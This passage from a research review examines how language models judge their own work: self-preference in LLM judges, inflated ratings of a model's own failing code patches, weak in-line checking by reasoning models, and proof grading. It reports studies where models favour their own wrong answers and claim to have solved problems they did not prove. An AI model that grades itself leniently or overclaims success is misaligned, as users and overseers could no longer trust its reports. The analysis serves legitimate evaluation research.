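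Take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with the right one. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question by a third model, and repeat the comparison. If $s$ is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer, averaged over both orders of presentation, then

$$\text{excess} = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

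When several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average $s$ over all of them. The question's difficulty and right answer stay the same, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 points higher than the roughly 34% it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of its apparent self-preference would therefore have occurred even if none of the answers compared had been its own. The 20-point difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only 20 questions, because the model got few problems wrong that a reference model got right.

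The table compares two large judges with two smaller ones. The probabilities for other models' answers are calculated from the excess that Roytburg and colleagues report.

| Judge | Task | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| | MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
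| | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| | MBPP+ | 38.7% | 29.7% | +9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 |
| | MMLU | 52.8% | 42.5% | +10.3 |
| | MBPP+ | 45.0% | 38.4% | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| | MBPP+ | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 |

On MATH-500, seven of the 11 judges had an excess of zero or less. (The paper's text says five, but its results table has seven.) Only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had a significantly positive excess. Across all 37,448 evaluation pairs, Roytburg and colleagues report that 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

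The 10.4% figure can be reproduced by averaging the relative change across the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summarisation, with equal weight for each. Judges with a negative excess therefore cancel out judges with a positive one. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, 37% of the measured self-preference remained, while for Llama-3.1-8B the baseline removed more than the amount measured. The 10.4% is an average of some judges with a sizeable excess and many with none, so it doesn't mean that every judge is slightly biased.

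The news summaries are notable because they come from the setting in which Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to self-recognition. When GPT-5 judged GPT-4's summary to be the worse one, GPT-4 gave that summary a probability of 47% to 49%. It gave losing summaries by other models a higher probability, by about 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on the other.

### Why Qwen2.5-72B has two very different rates

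On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 86% of the time, while Roytburg and colleagues found 54.1%. The difference comes mostly from how the two teams averaged their results.

The 86% is an average that gives all seven opponents equal weight. The harmful rate was 100% against five of them, but only 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. The 100% against Phi-3.5 is doubtful, because the same paper reports that all of Qwen's picks of its own answers against Phi-3.5 were legitimate, which can't be true if Qwen also picked its own wrong answers every time. Perhaps Phi-3.5 was never right when Qwen was wrong, in which case the harmful rate is undefined. Roytburg and colleagues list no result for this pair. Without Phi-3.5, the average falls to 83.9%.

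Another difference is that Chen and colleagues count votes, while Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities. If a judge gives its own answer a probability of 60% in both orders, the first study counts a full vote for that answer and the second counts 0.6. With probabilities instead of votes, the average over the remaining six opponents is 65.2%.

Finally, Roytburg and colleagues apparently pool all cases instead of weighting opponents equally. A weak opponent seldom gets a problem right that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so most cases must come from strong opponents such as GPT-4o. Against GPT-4o, Qwen gave its own wrong answers an average of only 40.6%, which brings the overall figure down further, to 54.1%. (The two teams ran their experiments separately, so the answers may also have differed somewhat.)

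When Qwen2.5-72B is wrong and another model is right, the other model is typically a strong opponent, and against strong opponents Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer only about half the time. This low rate matters for interpreting the 86%. The 100% rates each seem to be based on very few problems.

### Shared mistakes and persuasive errors

The baseline accounts for hard questions, but a positive excess over it still doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that repeats its own mistakes would also produce one. The same problem arises with verdicts on single solutions.

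Suppose a judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer by solving the problem again and voting for whichever answer matches its new result, or at random if neither does. On the problems it originally got wrong, it reaches the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and something else 30% of the time. It then votes for its own wrong answer in 50% + 15% = 65% of cases. If its wrong answer is replaced with another model's, the two are the same in 30% of cases. When they differ, the judge votes for the other model's answer only by chance, in 40% of cases (assuming that it never reaches that answer itself). It therefore votes for the other model's answer in 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40% = 47.5% of cases. The excess is 17.5 points, about as large as Qwen2.5-72B's, although this judge uses no information about who wrote each answer.

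A second alternative explanation, consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, is that a strong judge's wrong answers are more persuasive than the ones that replace them. Nearly every substitute for the answers of the best solver in an experiment has to come from a weaker model, so the excess should be positive even without favouritism, and for weak solvers it should be negative. The results roughly fit this pattern, as the excess is largest for large Qwen models and often negative for small Llama models.

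Roytburg and colleagues anticipated both objections. In one check they used only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, and in another only substitutes from the two models closest to the judge in solving accuracy. The table shows the average excess over MATH-500, MMLU and MBPP+ in percentage points, with standard errors. (The figures for all substitutes don't match the averages of the main results, so the team must have combined the data differently here.)

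| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 ± 1.7 | +7.9 ± 2.5 | +7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 ± 1.7 | +11.8 ± 2.4 | +3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 ± 1.8 | +13.5 ± 2.3 | +2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 ± 1.9 | −5.4 ± 2.8 | −3.7 ± 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 ± 1.5 | −1.9 ± 2.1 | −3.8 ± 1.5 |

In the first check, the three large judges still preferred their own version even when the other model had made the same mistake. This suggests that a shared final answer doesn't fully explain the preference. However, their own reasoning may have been easier for them to follow, so the result doesn't show that they recognised it as theirs.

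The second check is less reassuring than Roytburg and colleagues suggest. They consider its results consistent with their main ones because the signs mostly agree, but when the substitutes come from models of similar ability, the excess of all three large judges shrinks considerably, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is still about two standard errors above zero. To support their main method, they show that the judges' average win rates closely track those of their substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the matching works for judges in the middle of the range, but it can't help much with the best judge, which has few equals.

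These results are consistent with some real favouritism in large models, perhaps of several points, but they don't establish it. They show that a harmful rate of 86% doesn't mean a model favours itself in 86% of cases.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The judges described so far had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues also let five of them write an ordinary chain of thought before the verdict, and compared them with five models that reason at greater length. The longer-reasoning models were Llama and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they had learned long reasoning from examples rather than through their own reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the ordinary chains averaged roughly 100 to 240 tokens and the long ones 800 to 1,500.

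The table shows the harmful rate, averaged over the five models in each column.

| Task | No reasoning | Ordinary chain of thought | Long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

Reasoning helped everywhere, though less on MMLU, where many questions depend on knowing a fact. The first step, from no reasoning to an ordinary chain of thought, is a fairly clean comparison because the judge stays the same model. The second step, to distilled models, changes both the judge and the set of mistakes, because the distilled models judged their own answers, which differed from those of the ordinary models. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge with the highest harmful rate on MATH-500, also had no distilled counterpart.

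The harmful rate could also fall only because the judge has become better at finding the right answer. Testing whether reasoning reduces favouritism therefore requires measuring how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues measured this for the same five ordinary models with a chain of thought.

On MATH-500 the excess rose for three of the five judges and fell for the other two. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points. On MBPP+ it fell for four of the five. On MMLU it fell for all five, including Llama-3.3-70B, where it went from +23.3 to +9.7 points. The paper's text nevertheless reports a rise in self-preference on MMLU. This may refer to the probability that judges gave to their own wrong answers. That probability did rise for four of the five models, but their votes for other models' wrong answers rose even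 more.

The paper concludes that a chain of thought helps inconsistently. That is fair for math, but for the other two tasks the table shows reasoning helping more than the text suggests. The runs with and without a chain of thought also covered different numbers of cases (148 and 29 for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, for instance), so small differences between them mean little. None of these judges was a reasoning model, so the results don't show what happens to the excess after outcome-reward training.

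### The same error in the user's turn and in the model's own

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of authorship is to keep the text the same and change only who seems to have written it. Hidden markers in a conversation with a language model label each turn as the user's or the model's. Researchers can therefore insert a text into the model's turn, and the model will treat it as something it wrote.

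Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this method to test whether models correct errors. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already begins with the claim that the answer is 3. In the paper's example, a model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the error. The benchmark also includes 1,313 grade-school problems with planted reasoning errors and 448 harder problems with errors that language models made naturally.

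Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

The 14 open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%, about the figure for a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of those in its own. These models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, since they did so when the errors were in the user's turn.

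Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own turn more often than errors in the user's turn. The reasoning models included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained partly with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with thinking off and 89.4% with it on.

Most of this doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning itself. The distilled version of Llama-3.3-70B, which was only trained to imitate R1, recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in the user's turn on the grade-school problems. Its ordinary counterpart had a blind spot of 69% on the same problems. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without further training, adding the word "Wait" after the error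 reduced the blind spot of ordinary models by 89% on average.

Tsui attributes this to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the typical response contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas in two large collections of reasoning examples the medians are 30 and 170. Ordinary models are rarely trained on responses that start wrong and are then corrected, so they continue a wrong response as if it were right.

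This experiment measures in-line correction rather than judgement of a finished solution, and its two conditions differ in more than authorship. A user's wrong answer invites a reply, but nothing prompts the model to comment on its own sentence. Tsui therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not authorship. The effect is also much harder to measure for errors that models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected and moved them into the user's turn, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have caught some of these simply because they had a second chance.

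### Ratings of the same code in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models for explicit ratings, which is closer to self-verification. They tested ten models, including the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, each model wrote patches for real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The benchmark's tests then showed which patches worked.

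The model rated its patches under three conditions. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the second, it appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ratings and 0.5 for random ones. For GPT-5's own patches, it was 0.99 in the baseline, where GPT-5 rated the patch in a new conversation. When the patch was in GPT-5's own turn, it was 0.92 if the rating came after a follow-up question and 0.89 if it came within the same reply.

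The drop came mainly from failing patches. GPT-5 rated them higher when they appeared in its own turn, while its ratings of working patches rose less. A developer who accepts patches above a fixed rating would therefore accept more failing ones.

The quality of the answer and the difficulty of the question are the same in all three versions, so neither can explain this difference. Shared mistakes can't easily explain it either, since GPT-5 was equally prone to them in the new conversation. If models check less carefully whenever they answer a follow-up question, the same should happen with code by other models. Khullar and colleagues tested this by placing one model's patches in another model's turn, and the bias was much weaker or absent. When GPT-5's patches were placed in Claude Sonnet 4's turn, Claude's ratings had an area under the curve of 0.99 in both formats.

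So the effect requires both that the patch is the model's own and that it appears in the model's own turn. In a related test with insecure code, stating who wrote the patch had almost no effect. Average ratings differed by no more than about half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to no one. It isn't clear how models recognise their own patches. Their own text is more predictable to them, as in Lu and colleagues' analysis of similarity, but that is also true in a new conversation.

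Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 think longer before rating the risk of insecure code didn't consistently reduce its bias. Tsui, by contrast, found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but the errors in that test were written by others and placed in the model's turn. Khullar and colleagues also found little bias in their coding tests when they used this setup. Tests with planted errors may therefore understate how much reasoning models favour their own work.

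A baseline of 0.99 is very high for a model judging bugs that it had just failed to fix, so most of the failing patches probably had fairly obvious defects. The bias could be larger or smaller for subtler defects. The patches came from short exchanges rather than the long sessions in which coding agents usually work, and the newest models in the experiment date from August 2025.

The result is mostly encouraging for self-verification, because a developer can avoid this bias by asking for the verdict in a new conversation. Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both did this, so a bias that depends on the answer appearing in the model's own turn can't explain why their verifiers were lenient. A likelier cause is that the model repeats its mistakes when it checks the answer, and hiding the author's identity doesn't prevent this.

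## Whether checking during reasoning leaves errors that a second check can find

The reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested gained little from judging their own solutions, even in a new conversation, which removes one source of bias. One explanation is that the checks a model makes while reasoning work, so it has already removed the errors it can detect, and only the ones it misses are left for a second check. Another is that these checks are mostly ineffective. The model writes "let me check", goes over the same argument and approves it, and a second check repeats the same faulty reasoning.

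If checking during reasoning works, we should expect a good solver to judge its finished solutions poorly, and finding the remaining errors probably takes another model or new information. If it doesn't work, much of the model's chain of thought consists of useless checks, and training the model to judge solutions could improve both its verdicts and its solving.

### How good checking can make a verifier look poor

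Suppose a model's first drafts are wrong on 40 of 100 problems, and its in-line checks catch 30 of these errors, which it then fixes. A second pass finds 2 of the remaining 10 and rejects no correct solutions. By the usual measures the model is a poor verifier. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts, is 80%, and accuracy among accepted solutions rises only from 90% to 91.8%. Yet the model has found 32 of its 40 errors across both checks. A verifier that rejected only those 32 first drafts would have a false positive rate of 20% and would raise accuracy from 60% to 88%.

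The table compares this model with one whose in-line checks catch only 4 of the 40 errors.

| | Effective in-line checks | Ineffective in-line checks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in first drafts | 40 | 40 |
| Caught and repaired while solving | 30 | 4 |
| Left in finished solutions | 10 | 36 |
| Found by a second pass | 2 | 7 |
| False positive rate of the second pass | 80% | 81% |
| Share of all errors found | 80% | 28% |

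The false positive rates are almost the same, so researchers who examine only finished solutions can't use them to tell the two models apart. They would also need to know how many errors each model made before it checked.

Catching most errors while solving isn't enough to produce a strong selection effect. If each check had a 75% chance of catching any given error, a second pass would find 7 or 8 of the remaining 10. The second pass does badly only if some errors are much harder for the model to detect than others. Let $c$ be the chance that a check catches a particular error, and assume that this chance is the same in both passes. If $\bar c$ is the average over all errors, then

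$$\text{share of remaining errors that the second pass finds} = \bar c - \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{1-\bar c}$$

If a model always catches 28 of 40 errors and catches each of the other 12 one time in six, its first check catches 30 on average, and its second finds only about 1.7 of the remaining 10. The selection effect therefore depends on the model missing the same errors repeatedly. This is plausible, since Jin and colleagues found that models asked to solve a problem again usually gave the same or a compatible wrong answer. But it also makes the two explanations overlap. In both, a second pass repeats the model's mistakes, and they differ only in how many other mistakes the model has already corrected.

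### Phrases that suggest checking

Lu and colleagues favour the selection effect. They searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases that indicate checking and found at least one in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek's distilled models. The figure was 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that could improve their results somewhat by filtering their own solutions.

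The pattern fits, but it comes from comparing four model families that also differ in other ways. For instance, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models are stronger solvers, so they have less room for improvement whether or not their checks work.

A phrase also doesn't show that a check succeeded. The model may check a step that was already right, or check a wrong step and approve it. Both models in the example above could write "let me check" in every solution. An output counts if it contains a single listed phrase, and the list includes the words "wait" and "mistake" on their own.

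Longer outputs have more chances to contain a phrase, but length explains only part of the difference. If 1.5% of short outputs contain one, then at the same rate per token, about 14% of outputs ten times as long would, which is far below 73%.

Labelling each sentence by its function gives a better measure. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to sort 410,991 sentences from 15 models into categories such as analysing, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. GPT-5's labels agreed with human ones on 86% of a test set. Open reasoning models spent 9% to 12% of their tokens on verifying, compared with 3% to 5% for models without long reasoning. The difference in token counts was much larger. Qwen3-32B averaged 1,363 tokens of verifying per problem with thinking switched on and 91 with it off, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged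 24.

Reasoning models therefore write far more checks than ordinary models, but ordinary models check more often than the phrase counts suggest. This measure still doesn't show whether the checks find errors. It also can't be used on most commercial reasoning models, because their developers don't show the full chain of thought.

### How often later reasoning corrects the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then continue thinking, so we can compare their accuracy before and after the later checks. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *First Try Matters* for eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 chains of thought on problems from five math benchmarks. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that stated an answer to the problem, and human reviewers accepted about 94% of a sample of its extractions.

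Kang and colleagues compared consecutive answers that models stated while reasoning. The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of these pairs, and usually changed from wrong to right in less than 2%. They conclude that the models' checks during reasoning mainly confirm the first answer.

The 2% figure makes the checks look worse than they are, because a check can only correct an answer that is wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B stated about seven answers per chain, so 100 chains contain about 594 steps from one answer to the next. Its first answer was wrong in about 8 of every 100 chains. Even if the model had corrected all 8 at the next step and never changed its answer again, only about 1.3% of steps would have been corrections.

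The share of initial errors that later reasoning removes is more informative. We can estimate it for Qwen3-8B in two ways from Kang and colleagues' results. One compares the first answer in a chain of reasoning with the final answer. The other uses a separate experiment in which a small detector stopped the model as soon as it stated an answer. Both estimates subtract the right answers that turned wrong.

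| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed | Right when stopped early | Errors removed, by this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 94.4% | 54% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 76.9% | 14% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 90.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 65.0% | 17% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 77.9% | 19% |

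(The estimate for AMC in the last column uses a final accuracy of 93.0%, the figure given for the stopping experiment.)

The two estimates differ considerably, and both have weaknesses. Answers on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench can be expressions or lists, so the extraction may sometimes record a partial or badly formatted first answer as wrong. That would explain why stopping the model early gave better results than extracting first answers on those two benchmarks. Stopping early gave worse results on the other benchmarks, perhaps because the detector sometimes misidentified an intermediate value as an answer.

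By either estimate, later reasoning removed more than half of the initial errors on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, but less than a fifth on AIME. So the selection effect could be strong on easy problems, but it's hard to argue that it is on AIME, where most wrong first answers survived.

But a model can also check its work before giving its first answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first answer and 3,676 afterwards, whereas on MATH-500 the two parts were about equally long. The model may catch many mistakes during those first 10,000 tokens, and this method would count the benefit as a better first answer.

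Kang and colleagues' findings about training have the same ambiguity. They compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reasoning rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This is good evidence that outcome-reward training didn't improve the final round of checking in these models, but it could have improved checking at earlier steps.

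Training models on examples of corrections didn't help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains and varied the share of examples that included a corrected answer. Whether that share was zero or 100%, the fine-tuned models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

### Changes of approach

A model can also abandon its approach partway through, as in the earlier DeepSeek-R1-Zero transcript. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether such changes help. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and collected over a million chains of thought at different stages of training. They used GPT-4o to label the chains in which a model switched strategies, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

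Only 6.3% of all chains contained a switch. On math and cryptic crosswords, the results were as follows.

| Model and task | Chains with a switch | Accuracy without a switch | Accuracy with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |

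The pooled result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is even less favourable, with 2.6% accuracy in chains with a switch and 16.4% in the others. But this is mostly due to a third task, sliding-block puzzles, on which the model switched often and almost never succeeded.

In math, chains with a switch were clearly less accurate, but this doesn't show that switching did harm, because models may switch more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the 18-point accuracy gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to about 8 points. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to switch when an attempt is already going badly. If all of those attempts would otherwise have failed, a 14% success rate after switching would be an improvement.

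A second experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers decided when the model should reconsider. They queried Qwen2.5-1.5B again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think the problem through step by step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Sampling another answer without the instruction would also change many results in both directions, but it wouldn't raise average accuracy, so the instruction seems to have helped.

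Qwen2.5-1.5B's first attempts evidently contained many errors that it could fix, which counts against the selection effect for this model. But it rarely changed its approach unprompted, so it had probably removed few errors during those attempts. In this respect it resembles the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that gained from a second pass in Lu and colleagues' study. A proper test of the selection effect would give the same instruction to a model that already checks itself extensively.

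The study includes DeepSeek-R1 only to count switches, and the result is hard to use. The text gives a switch rate of at most 0.25%, but a table gives 5.0%. R1's accuracy on MATH-500 was also only about 54% without a switch, whereas a later version of R1 scored 98.4% in Kang and colleagues' experiment, so R1 probably didn't reason at its usual length here.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

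In-line checks can't help if the model has settled on its answer before it starts to write. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off a chain of thought at different points and making the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

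$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when cutting off the reasoning makes no difference. If CIR is near zero, the model would have given the same answer with little or no reasoning.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises. CIR, a measure of how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, fell on 19 and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little in the end, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason. So outcome rewards can make a model more accurate without making its written reasoning, or any checks in it, more useful.

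This supports the view that in-line checks can be empty, but doesn't show that they usually are. The model could learn to solve many of these tasks directly, which is unlikely to work for hard competition problems. CIR rose on some of the more mathematical tasks, including one in geometry, and rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

CIR also measures the whole chain, not just the checks. A model that finds its answer halfway through and spends the other half checking it will have a lower CIR than one that stops as soon as it has the answer, because cutting off a check that confirms the answer doesn't change the answer. The check might still have caught an error if there had been one.

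The same study includes a measure that is more relevant to second checks. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from each chain and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. If the two results match, the reasoning is clear enough to determine an answer by itself. Matches became less common on 17 of the 40 tasks during training, and some chains turned into vague plans with no calculations. A verifier can't find a faulty step in a chain like that, so it generally has to solve the problem again.

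### Signs of correctness inside the model

A model could also have some internal sign that an answer is wrong and fail to act on it. For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its intermediate answers were correct. They used QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each chain of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each part and compare it with the reference answer. The probes used the activations at the end of each part, and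 in many cases a weighted sum of them was enough.

The probes' area under the ROC curve, the measure used earlier for ratings of code patches, was generally above 0.7. For the distilled Llama-8B model, it was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on a set of logic questions. For the distilled Qwen-32B model, it was over 0.9 on AIME, though that test covered only 25 problems. A probe for ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Long reasoning may therefore make this information easier to extract. Probes trained on easier math were less reliable on AIME.

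These scores don't necessarily mean that a model can recognise a particular error, because a probe could score well just by detecting how hard a problem is. Suppose a test has equal numbers of answers to easy and hard problems, with 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones answered correctly. A probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would have an area under the curve of 0.85, but it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues could predict correctness to some extent well before the model had stated its answer, which would make sense if part of the signal reflects difficulty.

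They also used the probe to stop the reasoning once its confidence in an answer passed a threshold. For the distilled Llama-8B model on MATH, this saved 19% of tokens while accuracy stayed at 88.6%. A lower threshold saved 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. At a similar length, stopping after a fixed number of answers was about 5 points less accurate than using the probe.

So the model often kept checking when the probe already indicated that its answer was probably right. Stopping early didn't make the model more accurate, and the failure that matters for self-verification is the opposite one, in which a model accepts a wrong answer. To show that models have information their verdicts don't reflect, researchers would have to compare the probe with the model's own verdict on the same finished solutions. The strongest evidence would be a probe that separates right from wrong solutions to the same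 problem after the model has accepted them all.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct test would compare errors that a model corrected while solving with errors that it left in. Researchers could cut a chain of thought at its first answer and have the model write up a solution from there. The same model would then judge both these early solutions and its usual finished ones in a new conversation. Cutting the chain this way is practical, since Kang and colleagues did something similar to prepare training data, and the model kept the answer from the cut more than 99.5% of the time.

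If in-line checks work and selection explains the weak verdicts, the verifier should reject most of the early errors that the full chain later corrected and accept most of those that it left uncorrected. If the checks are ineffective, the full chain should correct few errors, and the verifier should accept most early errors, corrected or not. The comparison should cover easy and hard problems separately, because the results on MATH-500 and AIME suggest that the answer may depend on difficulty. It would also need to include errors that the model catches before it states any answer, perhaps by cutting chains at intermediate results that researchers can check.

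A second verifier of similar ability from another model family could then judge the errors that remain after the solver's own checking. If it caught many of them, they would be mistakes that the solver in particular tends to miss, but if it missed them too, they would be hard to detect in general.

Researchers could also examine the errors in the second pass. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) does a version of this on open-ended tasks, testing whether a model that reflects on a failed attempt fails again in the same way. A repeated mistake wouldn't settle the question alone, because both explanations predict it for the errors that remain. If the model also repeated mistakes of a kind it regularly corrects while solving, that would be evidence against the selection effect, which predicts that it should catch those.

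All the measurements above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may check themselves better, but outside researchers can run the direct test only on models whose chain of thought they can read and cut.

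## Judging mathematical proofs

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is about sums of powers of binomial coefficients. For positive integers $k$ and $n$, let

$$S_k(n) = \binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k$$

The task is to find every $k$ for which $S_k(n)$ is divisible by $n+1$ for all $n$, and to prove the answer. For $n = 2$ the sum is $2 + 2^k$, which is divisible by 3 only if $k$ is even. This rules out all odd $k$, and a few more trials suggest that all even $k$ work. They do, but proving it for every $n$ is the hard part. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 11 reasoning models on this problem, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

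Training that rewards only the final answer would give a correct guess full reward, even without an argument to support it. Consistent with this, Petrov and colleagues found that the models often checked a few small cases and then asserted that the pattern held in general, which works well when only the answer counts.

A verifier also can't check a proof the usual way, by solving the problem again and comparing answers. If the task is to prove a given statement, valid and invalid proofs end with the same line. A second proof would show only that the statement is true, and it may share no steps with the proof being judged. The verifier has to follow the argument it was given, as in *Hard2Verify*. Even then, a model that treats a false lemma as true can use it in a proof and accept it again when checking that proof.

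### Model and human grades in 2025

Petrov and colleagues gave each model the six USAMO problems four times, and two experts graded every solution from 0 to 7. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions among the 264 solutions were two in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous proof.

The researchers then asked three reasoning models, o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, to grade the same solutions. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. The table shows average totals out of 42, calculated from the published scores. The four best solvers were the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

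| Grader | Four best solvers | Other seven solvers | Grader's own proofs | Human grade for those proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 1.5 | – | – |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 | 15.9 | 8.0 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 1.5 |

o3-mini inflated the grades for its own proofs by a factor of about 22, the most in the study. Self-preference explains little of this, because o3-mini could hardly tell good proofs from bad ones, whoever wrote them, and it inflated other models' grades almost as much. It gave o1-pro 19.3 points and QwQ 23.8, although the experts gave both only 1.2.

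The grades from o4-mini were much closer to the experts', but they favoured OpenAI's models. Among the seven weaker solvers, o4-mini overrated the two OpenAI models by 10.9 points on average and the other five by 3.3. It overrated its own proofs by 7.9 points, slightly less than the average of 8.6 for the other three OpenAI models. The bias therefore came from something OpenAI's models had in common, perhaps their style or the kinds of step they leave out, rather than from o4-mini having written the proofs.

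### Missing steps and disagreement between judges

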